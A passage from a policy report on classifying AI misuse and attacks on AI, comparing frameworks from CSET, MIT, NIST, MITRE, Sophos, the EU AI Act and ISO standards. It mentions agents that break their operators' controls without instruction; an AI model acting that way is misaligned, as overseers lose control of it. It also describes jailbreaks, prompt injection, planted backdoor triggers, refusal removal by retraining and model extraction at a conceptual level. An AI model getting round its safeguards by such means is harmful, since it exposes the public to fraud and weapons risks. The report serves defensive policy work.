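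Hoffmann's examples of misuse and attacks, the two intentional categories, show that the classification depends little on the actor's skill. The misuse examples include state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China who used ChatGPT as a tool for phishing and other deception against targets in defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency. The attack examples include ordinary users who used prompts to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards soon after its release. A benchmark designer who adopted these categories and then dropped "attacks on AI systems" would still cover the state-sponsored hackers but exclude many novices.

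Hoffmann allows the categories to overlap. People often attack AI systems to misuse them, and in the database they do so mainly by jailbreaking. Hackers can choose from dozens of prompting strategies to get malware or a phishing email from a model. CSET's method lets one incident have several mechanisms, so the novice with the pasted jailbreak would count under both, and CSET's counts do not add up to 200.

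Some cases fit the scheme less well. In one campaign, trolls mass-reported TikTok posts by minority creators so that the automated moderation system would remove them. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse, although the trolls fed the system misleading input to make it reach the wrong decision, which is very close to an attack. The argument for misuse is that the system worked as built, and the trolls exploited its normal function rather than a security flaw. Marchal and colleagues also separate capabilities from vulnerabilities in this way. The distinction is clear enough when a chatbot writes a fraudulent email, but much less clear for a system that anyone can manipulate through its normal operation.

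Hoffmann separates misuse from attacks because they need different remedies. A model cannot detect why a user wants an email, so a filter strict enough to stop phishing messages will probably block some legitimate ones. A defence against one attack often fails against others of the same class. Hoffmann recommends that developers assume some part of the system will fail under attack and ensure that no important output depends on a single input.

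As in the DeepMind data, most attacks in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments that caused no real-world harm. For instance, researchers showed that they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into oncoming traffic and that ChatGPT could leak personal details from its training data. Hoffmann covers only attacks on systems already in use, because all the relevant incidents in the database were of that kind. This leaves out attacks that corrupt a model's training data before its release.

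### Where MIT puts attackers

MIT's *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. It classifies them by cause and by subject, dividing the subjects into seven domains with 24 subdomains.

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists misuse under "Malicious actors and misuse", which has subdomains for disinformation and surveillance, for cyberattacks and weapons, and for fraud and scams. It lists attacks on AI systems under "Privacy and security", in a subdomain called "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks".

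The "Malicious Actors" domain in MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* excludes people who attack AI systems, although they are malicious actors too. The repository's subdomain for cyberattacks covers the use of AI in attacks, such as to write malware, whereas Hoffmann uses "cyberattacks" for attacks on AI systems. Slattery and colleagues built the repository partly to deal with this sort of confusion, in which one word covers different risks or one risk has several names.

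Slattery and colleagues started with a widely cited 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, tried to fit every risk they had collected into it, and changed it where it failed. The 2022 taxonomy had a category for malicious uses of a model but no suitable place for attacks on the model itself. Security vulnerabilities and attacks were among the most common risks that did not fit, so Slattery and colleagues added a subdomain for them.

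Many other documents have the same gap. In the 2026 version, the average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. A breakdown by subject appears in the preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which its authors updated in 2025 to cover 65 documents:

| Category | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious actors and misuse (whole domain)** | 71% | 16% |
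| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 5% |
| **AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks** | 37% | 7% |

Comparing 71% with 37% is a little unfair, since a whole domain will tend to appear in more documents than one subdomain. But security vulnerabilities and attacks also appear in fewer documents than any of the three misuse subdomains, yet account for more of the individual risks. This is probably because most writers leave attacks out, and the minority who include them divide them into many separate risks.

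According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the maintainers added nine frameworks in December 2025, which brought the total to 74. If the earlier coding stayed the same, more frameworks must still cover malicious actors than attacks. Even if all nine additions covered attacks and none covered malicious actors, about 45% of the frameworks would cover attacks and 62% would cover malicious actors.

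Two of the additions also show that writers still disagree about how to classify jailbreaks. A survey by Wang and colleagues puts jailbreaking under malicious use, while a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues counts it as a security vulnerability. Slattery and colleagues also treat it as a security vulnerability. They assign each risk only to its most relevant subdomain, so a jailbreak used to commit fraud counts once, and they don't record the overlap that CSET can.

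The share of documents that mention a risk indicates how much writers worry about it, not how often it happens. Slattery and colleagues recorded neither the likelihood nor the severity of the risks. A separate MIT project, the AI Incident Tracker, applies the same categories to actual events in the AI Incident Database. According to its *How is AI harming us?*, a language model has classified 1,600 incidents. Malicious actors are the largest domain, and the tracker places the vast majority of incidents in that domain under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

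In an older version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, malicious actors accounted for 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, and 329 of these were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents reported in 2025.

Attacks on AI systems are much harder to find. An earlier automatic classification on the AI Incident Database website lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse and only 76 under privacy and security, a domain that includes privacy leaks as well as attacks. In the risk documents, the two domains are much closer, at 16% and 12% of all risks. Risk documents may give too much weight to privacy and security, or incident reports may miss many cases, but the counts alone don't show which.

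The exact figures also make the classifications look more certain than they are. MIT's researchers report that the language model agrees with expert consensus roughly as well as two experts agree with each other, but they have not completed a systematic validation study. They advise readers to treat any pattern as indicative.

### What news reports miss

The incident data from all three organisations suggest a great deal of simple misuse and very few attacks, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the sources were independent. CSET and MIT's incident project draw on the same database, which depends largely on journalism, and Marchal and colleagues also relied on media reports, so any bias in press coverage will affect all three.

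Marchal and colleagues expect journalists to favour sensational cases and those that directly affect what people see and hear. Hoffmann likewise warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or touch on a current debate. These descriptions fit a deepfake of a politician but not an attempt to copy a model's parameters through repeated queries.

An attack enters such a dataset only if somebody notices it, realises that an AI system was involved and makes it public, and a journalist then thinks it worth a story. Deepfake fraud easily meets these conditions, because the victim knows about the lost money and the fake video makes a good story. A skilled attacker tries not to be noticed. Someone who extracts a model leaves it running normally, and the company that owns it may be the only one able to detect the theft. Marchal and colleagues point out that companies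 may keep such information private.

Skilled misuse can be just as hard to see. A bank customer who receives a phishing email cannot tell whether a chatbot helped to write it, let alone how expert the sender was. The public learned of the malware developer who used ChatGPT because OpenAI published a report. Hoffmann's example of state-sponsored hackers also comes from a disclosure, by Microsoft and OpenAI.

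The effect on the counts could be very large. The ratio of misuse to attacks in a set of news reports depends on how common each is and on how likely each is to be reported:

*Reported ratio = true ratio × (chance that misuse is reported ÷ chance that an attack is reported)*

Excluding research and testing, Marchal and colleagues recorded 210 instances of exploitation and two of compromise, a ratio of 105 to 1. If misuse were ten times as likely as an attack to make the news, the true ratio would be about 10 to 1, and if it were a hundred times as likely, about 1 to 1. These multipliers are illustrative, since none of the three projects measured how likely incidents were to be reported. The ratio would be uncertain even without this reporting bias, because the data include only two compromises.

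Jailbreaking suggests that the DeepMind data can miss many incidents. All four instances in the data come from research, yet Hoffmann describes jailbreaking as a popular technique among ordinary users and criminal hackers. Marchal and colleagues caution that jailbreaks and other attacks may be happening without publicity. Model extraction appears once in their data, also in research, whereas Google's later threat report on its own products described frequent attempts. The periods differ, so some of the contrast may reflect a real increase, but Google could also see traffic that journalists could not.

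None of this shows that skilled attacks are common. The counts are good evidence that people have done considerable harm with AI systems without attacking them, much of it with little technical knowledge. But because the counts tell us little about how often skilled adversaries attack AI systems or succeed, they only weakly support any argument that such attacks are too rare to include.

Lists of security flaws have the opposite weakness. *Position* (2024), which calls for standardized reporting of AI security incidents, observes that recorded vulnerabilities are often well known, but it is unclear whether anyone has exploited them in practice. An incident report may describe the harm without the technique that caused it, while a vulnerability report may describe a technique without any resulting harm. The paper argues that reports of AI security incidents need specific information about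 both the system and the incident that conventional reporting does not supply.

To improve incident data, Marchal and colleagues suggest an anonymised scheme like the aviation industry's for sharing safety information, and Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory. TIME reports that Simon Mylius, who produced the automatic classification of the AI Incident Database, is working on a method borrowed from disease surveillance to interpret noisy media reports. Companies can also publish their own case records, as Anthropic did in 2026 for misuse of its Claude models.

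MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the scheme that comes closest to addressing hidden attacks. Companies can use it to confidentially report model tampering, malicious data injection and similar acts, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Confidentiality encourages companies to report attacks they would otherwise hide, but it also keeps the reports out of public databases, so outside researchers will see any increase in reporting only if MITRE publishes totals.

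## NIST's attack taxonomy and its guidance on misuse

MIT's researchers gave each risk a single category, so they had to decide whether a jailbreak was misuse or an attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers misuse and attacks in separate documents, and jailbreaks appear in both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks on AI systems. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) advises developers on how to keep people from using their models to cause serious harm. Compliance with either document is voluntary. Both cover skilled adversaries, but neither fully describes a case in which someone attacks a model to misuse it.

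Only AI 100-2 is final. NIST published the current edition in March 2025, replacing one from January 2024. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft successor that focuses on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. NIST (2026) invited comments on the draft until 18 December. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" where the 2025 edition has "artificial intelligence". This seems to be mainly a change of vocabulary, since the two abstracts are otherwise almost identical.

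The AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, issued drafts of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and January 2025. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the project ends there, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft defines a dual-use foundation model as a large, general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It took this definition from an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

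### How AI 100-2 classifies an attack

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, such as a fraud detector, from generative ones, such as a chatbot. They then classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle when the attack occurs.

| | Categories for generative systems |
|---|---|
| **Goal** | Disrupting availability; violating integrity; compromising privacy; enabling misuse |
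| **Stage** | Training; deployment |
| **Capabilities** | Control of training data; ability to send queries; control of outside material that the model reads; control of the model's parameters |
| **Knowledge** | Full (white-box); partial (gray-box); little or none (black-box) |

An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely access to a system. For example, an attacker might send inputs that take so much computation that the model responds slowly to everyone else. An attack on integrity makes a system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, as when small changes to an image cause a classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

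A privacy attack exposes restricted information. In one case, researchers got language models to reproduce fragments of copyrighted *New York Times* articles. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for attacks that expose secrets about the model itself, which security specialists would usually call confidentiality attacks. Model extraction therefore counts as a privacy attack even if it reveals no personal data. Model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because someone who has learned a model's parameters can use white-box methods against it.

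When an attack can take place depends partly on the attacker's capabilities. An attacker who controls part of the training data can corrupt a model before its release, but one who can only send queries must wait until it is in use. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. White-box attacks require an unusually well-informed attacker, but developers can use them to test a system against the worst case, including an attacker who knows its defences.

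None of these categories measures skill. "Capabilities" refers to what the attacker controls, and "knowledge" to what the attacker knows about the target. A novice who pastes in a published jailbreak and an expert who invents one can both have black-box access to a deployed model and aim to enable misuse. The expert might count as a gray-box attacker after learning something about the model's design, but the taxonomy has no category for expertise, money or persistence. AI 100-2 mentions these qualities only in passing, for example in a warning that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around the usual protections against extraction.

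NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.) explicitly excludes failures that involve no adversary. It also explicitly leaves conventional cyberattacks, including those on the platforms that host AI systems, to other taxonomies. Copying a model's weights by breaking into a company's servers would therefore seem to fall outside its scope, although extracting the same information through queries falls inside it.

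### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

The goal of enabling misuse applies only to generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues define it as deliberately circumventing technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, such as refusal training. Jailbreaks are the most familiar method, but attackers can also retrain a model to remove its refusals or plant a hidden trigger in its training data that later works as a universal jailbreak. The category exists because developers tried to prevent misuse with technical restrictions, and those restrictions became a new target for attackers.

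The January 2024 edition called this goal "abuse" and defined it as repurposing a system's intended use through indirect prompt injection. The typical attacker under that definition was an outsider who planted text for the system to read, whereas under the 2025 definition it is a user who wants a forbidden answer. The terminology hasn't fully settled. The 2025 edition uses "misuse enablement" in the text and "misuse violations" in the index, and both it and the 2026 draft still list "abuse" as a keyword.

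Under the new definition, misusing a model is an attack only if there is a technical restriction to get around. Breaking a company's terms of service is not an attack by itself.

AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.) classifies attacks but not the harmful content an attacker is trying to obtain, because attackers can often use the same techniques against different models and for different kinds of misuse. MLCommons separated attacks from hazards for much the same reason, but it kept a list of each.

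### Threat profiles in AI 800-1

In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute considers the potential harm first and then who might cause it. Before training a model, a developer should forecast its capabilities, using evidence from similar models already in use, and then list threat profiles. Each profile identifies a malicious task, the actors who might attempt it, how they could use the model and how harm would result.

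For the phishing campaign against the bank, the task would be stealing customers' passwords, and the actor might be a small criminal group. The group could use the model to write emails and build a fake website, and the harm would come when it emptied the customers' accounts. A single capability may need several profiles because different actors, such as criminals and governments, might use an automated search for software flaws in different ways.

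The appendix on cyber misuse groups actors by motive and sophistication. It distinguishes state-linked hackers from financially motivated criminals, and those who develop their own tools from those who use off-the-shelf ones. It also mentions activists, individuals and groups that sell hacking capabilities to others. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse separates states from three kinds of non-state actor:

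- an organised violent group with some funding and possibly access to laboratories
- an individual with advanced scientific training
- a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources

For each of these, a developer can assess scientific skill, available time, access to materials and ability to use AI models, which includes the ability to circumvent safeguards or steal a model's weights. The draft therefore treats skill in the harmful activity as separate from skill in attacking AI. For example, a virologist who has never written a jailbreak would have a different profile from an expert jailbreaker who has never worked in a laboratory. The malicious user described in the first MLCommons draft had neither skill.

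After writing the profiles, the developer estimates how much risk the model adds beyond what actors can already do with other tools. In the cyber appendix, the AI Safety Institute suggests three ways a model could increase harm. Automation lets an attacker carry out more attacks with the same resources, attainment makes each attack more likely to succeed, and accessibility lets more people attempt them. Phishing emails tailored to particular victims tend to work better than generic ones but take longer to write, so a model that writes them quickly could improve an existing criminal's success rate.

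The appendix gives a worked example for automation. If the time for each attack falls by a given share, the number of attacks an actor can attempt becomes:

*New number of attacks = current number ÷ (1 − share of time saved)*

A model that automates a task taking up 20% of an operation would allow 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If harm rose in proportion, the model would increase it by 25%. The AI Safety Institute warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. Each additional target may be harder to attack than the last, which would reduce the effect, but cheaper attacks could also bring in new attackers, which would increase it.

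This method gives developers a reason to consider both novices and professionals. Accessibility mostly concerns people who couldn't have carried out an attack before, while automation and attainment also matter for people who already could, so a test that represented only novices would miss much of the additional harm.

For chemical and biological weapons, however, the draft suggests that developers might focus on less sophisticated actors. A team with a professional laboratory may be likely to succeed without AI, so access to a model would change its prospects less. This argument about uplift applies only where the model adds little to what experts can already do, and it does not address how well experts could defeat the model's safeguards.

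### Jailbreaks and stolen models

The AI Safety Institute distinguishes unauthorised use of a model from unauthorised access to it. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has legitimate access but uses it for a forbidden purpose, while a thief who copies the weights never had permission to access them. The guidance covers both because either can lead to misuse.

To guard against theft, a developer should consider how motivated and sophisticated potential thieves might be, and whether they might include employees. Recommended measures include limiting staff access to the weights, requiring two people to approve certain actions and hiring testers to try to break in. If secrecy is essential to preventing misuse, the developer should build the model only once it has adequately reduced the risk of theft, and change or halt development if that risk later becomes too high.

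The main test for jailbreaks is red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The developer should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attackers it is concerned about. If the red team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access to the model or an easier task. The team should also know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. Red-teaming is therefore better suited than the MLCommons benchmark's fixed attacks to showing what a persistent expert could do to a particular model.

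The AI Safety Institute acknowledges that developers may not be able to match a malicious actor's resources or specialist knowledge, and that there are few ways to assess safeguards under real-world conditions. It suggests leaving a margin of safety, partly because attackers will keep finding ways around safeguards after a model's release.

A developer could follow this guidance and still do little about the most capable attackers. According to the biological appendix, basic access restrictions and identity checks can manage many of the risks, and the strongest protection for model weights may be unnecessary unless the threat assessment identifies sophisticated, well-resourced actors. Leaving these actors out after an assessment is more defensible than assuming from the start that they don't matter. But the developer carries out the assessment itself, and if it underestimates its adversaries,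 it will probably underprotect its model.

### One jailbreak in both documents

Suppose the criminal group in the phishing profile has little technical skill. A member pastes a published jailbreak into a chatbot, which then provides a fraudulent email and instructions for setting up a fake bank website. The two NIST documents lead to quite different descriptions of this event.

| | AI 100-2 | AI 800-1 |
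|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | A user with query access and little knowledge of the model | A financially motivated group with limited skill |
| **Act** | A direct prompting attack during deployment | Unauthorised use of legitimate access |
| **Goal** | Enabling misuse | Stealing customers' passwords |
| **Technique** | The type of jailbreak | No classification in the main guidance |
| **Harm** | No classification | The customers' losses and the model's contribution to them |

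The AI 100-2 description would be the same if the chatbot had instead supplied instructions for making a nerve agent, although the potential harm would be far greater. Using a different type of jailbreak to get the same phishing material would hardly change the group's AI 800-1 threat profile, but the developer might need a different fix.

A developer who used only AI 100-2 could work out how a safeguard failed but not how much the failure mattered. With AI 800-1 alone, the developer could estimate the danger and report that a red team had got past the safeguards, but would need to find terms for the technique elsewhere. The AI Safety Institute recommends recording a red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and success, but does not list attack methods.

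Some cases fit only one of the two documents. A novice whose plain request succeeds and a professional who never triggers a refusal both belong in an AI 800-1 threat profile, but neither has carried out an attack under AI 100-2. An attacker who only slows a chatbot down for other customers has attacked its availability without misusing its abilities, so AI 800-1 doesn't clearly cover the case.

NIST has since covered the two subjects together in other work. The preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until January 2026, covers both securing AI systems and stopping cyberattacks that use AI. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting about several kinds of incidents, including cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction.

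A third kind of incident involves no malicious person. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, concerns agents that break their operators' controls without being instructed to. Its definition excludes actions directed by the operator or by "any adversarial source", which rules out both misuse and attacks by outsiders.

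### MITRE ATLAS and the Sophos scheme

MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the confidential reporting scheme for AI incidents, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods. In November 2025, ATLAS listed 16 tactics and 84 techniques. AI 100-2 groups attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, whereas ATLAS, like MITRE's older catalogue of conventional hacking methods, organizes them by the steps of an attack. According to Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, ATLAS focuses on attacks against AI and only marginally covers attacks that use AI.

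Sophos, a cybersecurity company, published a taxonomy in 2026 to give defenders a quick first label for an incident. It divides AI threats into "malicious use of AI" and "malicious targeting of AI", which closely resembles the distinction between misuse and attacks. Sophos argues that the two need different responses, a difference that a single count of "AI-related incidents" would hide. Malicious use mostly means more attacks, arriving faster, and existing security tools may still catch many of them. Malicious targeting is more a problem of trust and supply chains, which organisations can better address through policy and secure design.

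Sophos subdivides malicious use by how much of the work the AI does. A person may use a model to write a phishing email and then send it themselves, use the model to support an attack in progress, or set a goal and let an agent carry out the steps. This scale doesn't measure the attacker's skill. Sophos's examples of the middle level include LameHug, malware that used a hosted language model to generate its commands. Ukraine's cyber emergency team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to the state-linked group APT28. A capable attacker appears under malicious use here because the attack used the model as a tool and did not target it.

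Some of Sophos's examples don't fit this division neatly. Sophos counts fake installers for popular AI products as targeting AI, although the victims are people looking for software and the attacker need not attack any AI system. It classifies hijacking an AI-powered workflow to send users malicious content as malicious use, although the attacker has to compromise the workflow first.

The Sophos taxonomy has no separate subcategory for jailbreaking. The criminal group's email would probably count as an "AI-generated lure", a label that doesn't show that someone defeated a safeguard to produce it. Sophos recommends using ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy for closer analysis after the first label, but a defender who sees only the finished email may not be able to tell that a jailbreak took place.

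## European Union law and the idea of foreseeable misuse

Unlike NIST's voluntary guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it also deals with misuse and attacks in separate provisions. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, Article 9 requires providers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and Article 15 requires them to protect the system against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots.

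None of these provisions excludes skilled adversaries. But legislators took the idea of foreseeable misuse from product safety, where the typical misuser is a careless or impatient customer, and applied it to products that people can manipulate by typing the right words.

### What a provider has to foresee

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so the way a provider describes its product partly determines what counts as misuse. An earlier draft, archived by Digital Policy Alert, referred to the intended purpose "as indicated in instructions for use". The final definition omits those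 words, which makes it harder for a provider to rely on its instructions alone if its advertising suggested a different use.

Suppose a provider sells a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers, and has designed and tested it only for hiring. If an employer used the scores to decide which existing staff to dismiss, that could be foreseeable misuse even if the employer meant no harm. The definition contains no test of intent or skill, so it covers more than deliberate attempts to cause harm. However, it excludes any use, including a deliberately harmful one, that the provider could not reasonably have predicted.

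The European Commission's text of *Article 9* sets out a risk-management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the risks of using the system as intended, estimates the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and evaluates any further risks found through monitoring after release. It then adopts measures to reduce the risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

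The law is less clear about how much the provider must do about misuse. The step on adopting measures refers only to the risks of intended use, but a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's text of *Recital 65* supports the wider reading, since it includes foreseeable misuse among the risks providers should reduce. Under the recital, providers should not have to give a system specific additional training for this purpose, although they are encouraged to consider it. This is a large concession for chatbots, because further training is one of the main ways to strengthen their refusals. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the law.

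The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, interprets Article 9 as requiring a risk assessment for use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor". Article 9 does not mention malicious people, but the definition of foreseeable misuse does not exclude them. A provider that considered only honest users would be taking a considerable legal risk.

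### Outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve several types of attack. For the interview chatbot, they might look like this:

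| Attack named in Article 15 | Possible example |
|---|---|
| **Data poisoning** | Someone plants false records in the data that the chatbot learns from |
| **Model poisoning** | Someone tampers with a ready-made component before the provider builds it in |
| **Adversarial examples or model evasion** | An applicant words an answer so that the chatbot misjudges it |
| **Confidentiality attacks** | A competitor extracts personal data or details of the model |

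The list also includes "model flaws", which are weaknesses rather than attacks. It does not name jailbreaks or prompt injection, but it sets out what a provider's measures must include, so other attacks may also count.

A separate paragraph of Article 15 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, such as robustness to natural changes in the data a model receives.

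Article 15 requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and does not rank attackers by skill. A provider might therefore decide that a low-stakes system need not withstand attacks by a hostile state. It would have to justify that decision for its own product, which is more demanding than excluding expert attackers from the outset.

### Testing and securing the most capable models

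Articles 9 and 15 would probably not apply to the phishing campaign against the bank, because an ordinary commercial chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. The model behind it may still come under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

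The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55* lists four duties. A provider must:

- evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources
- track and report serious incidents
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Adversarial testing mainly concerns people who might get the model to do something harmful, while cybersecurity mainly concerns people who might steal or tamper with it. Article 55 does not use the term "foreseeable misuse". In the definition of systemic risk, "reasonably foreseeable" describes the negative effects, not the user's behaviour. A provider therefore cannot ignore a route to large-scale harm just because it involves an unusually capable user.

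Article 55 gives little detail about how to carry out these duties. Providers can follow a code of practice or show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

### Threat actors in the Code of Practice

Independent experts prepared the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary tool published in July 2025. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET described the chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

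The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

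Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The weapons and cyberattack categories cover both models that let more people carry out an attack and models that make capable attackers more dangerous. A single phishing campaign against one bank's customers would probably be too small to count as a systemic risk.

Signatories develop scenarios for each risk and then model the risk by working out how the harm could occur. They must use methods that are at least state of the art and draw on information from model tests, experts, past incidents and other sources. Incident databases alone would be a poor basis because they record so few skilled attacks. The Code does not specify which attackers the scenarios must include, so two companies could assess the same risk with quite different adversaries in mind.

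Samwald and colleagues put jailbreaking under safety and theft under security. Safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and attacks that retrain the model. A company must also leave a margin of safety in case people circumvent its safeguards. After release, it monitors how people use the model, for instance by watching public forums and collecting information about breaches of its usage rules. A company that does this should notice a popular jailbreak fairly quickly.

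The security commitment covers unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors its protections should stop. The goal must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other actors the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. The Code does not list states by name, so each company judges whether to include them, though one whose model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service could hardly leave such services out. AI developers can use their own attacker classes to set the goal.

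ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives examples of the required protections, such as keeping a register of every device that stores a model's parameters, preventing anyone from copying them to unmanaged devices and restricting entry to data centres.

Samwald and colleagues exempt a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption does not cover safety measures, so the company must still make the model's safeguards robust against jailbreaks.

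### Dates and amendments as of December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late.

| Provision | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 55**, for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
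| **New bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material** | None | 2 December 2026 |
| **Articles 9 and 15**, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **Articles 9 and 15**, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most high-risk systems already on the market by these dates will be exempt unless their designs change significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

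The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the wording of Articles 9, 15 and 55 unchanged, but two additions could affect how Articles 9 and 15 apply. The Commission can limit the requirements of these two articles for certain products if other EU laws give equivalent protection. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, this applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

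The new bans cover AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also cover other systems if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that can be achieved without significant technical modification, and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. A recital adds that providers should take into account foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable circumvention of their safeguards "without significant technical modification".

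This is the clearest statement in the AI Act that getting around a safeguard can be foreseeable misuse. Pasting in a prompt does not modify the system, but retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals would probably be a significant modification. The rule applies only to these two bans, though, and legislators did not add similar wording to Article 9.

### From machine guards to steering wheels

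The concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse is much older than the AI Act. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives safety guidance to writers of technical standards, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive has almost the same definition, and Recital 65 of the AI Act repeats the quoted phrase.

Predictable behaviour includes lapses of concentration and shortcuts, but it can also be deliberate. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, says that foreseeable misuse may be intentional or unintentional. ISO 14119 covers interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. Workers sometimes defeat interlocks to save time, so designers have to make them harder to defeat by hand or with readily available objects such as tape, coins or wire. Under the standard,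 designers have to plan for a worker taping down a switch, even though the worker is deliberately disabling a safeguard.

Carmakers have drawn a narrower boundary. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's systems work without a fault but are not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can result from a driver's overconfidence in the system. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Its definition of misuse also excludes deliberate alterations and use intended to cause harm.

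A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), covers attackers. Engineers identify what an attacker might target, work out attack paths, and rate the damage and feasibility of each attack. One method of rating feasibility considers the time, expertise, knowledge of the component, opportunity and equipment that an attacker would need. This method explicitly includes skill, which NIST's AI 100-2 does not. An attack that a layperson can carry out is more feasible, and so riskier, than an equally damaging one that requires a team of experts.

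| Conduct | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| A driver trusts the assistance system too much and looks at a phone | Covered as misuse | Not covered |
| A driver hangs a weight on the wheel so that the car detects a "hand" | Probably excluded as feature abuse | Not clearly covered |
| A hacker sends false commands to the car's electronics | Excluded as a cybersecurity threat | Covered |

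The driver with the weight may not fit either standard, although the trick is easy to predict. In 2018 the US road-safety regulator ordered a company to stop selling a device made for this purpose. A jailbreak copied from a forum raises much the same problem for AI.

### When everyone has the same jailbreak

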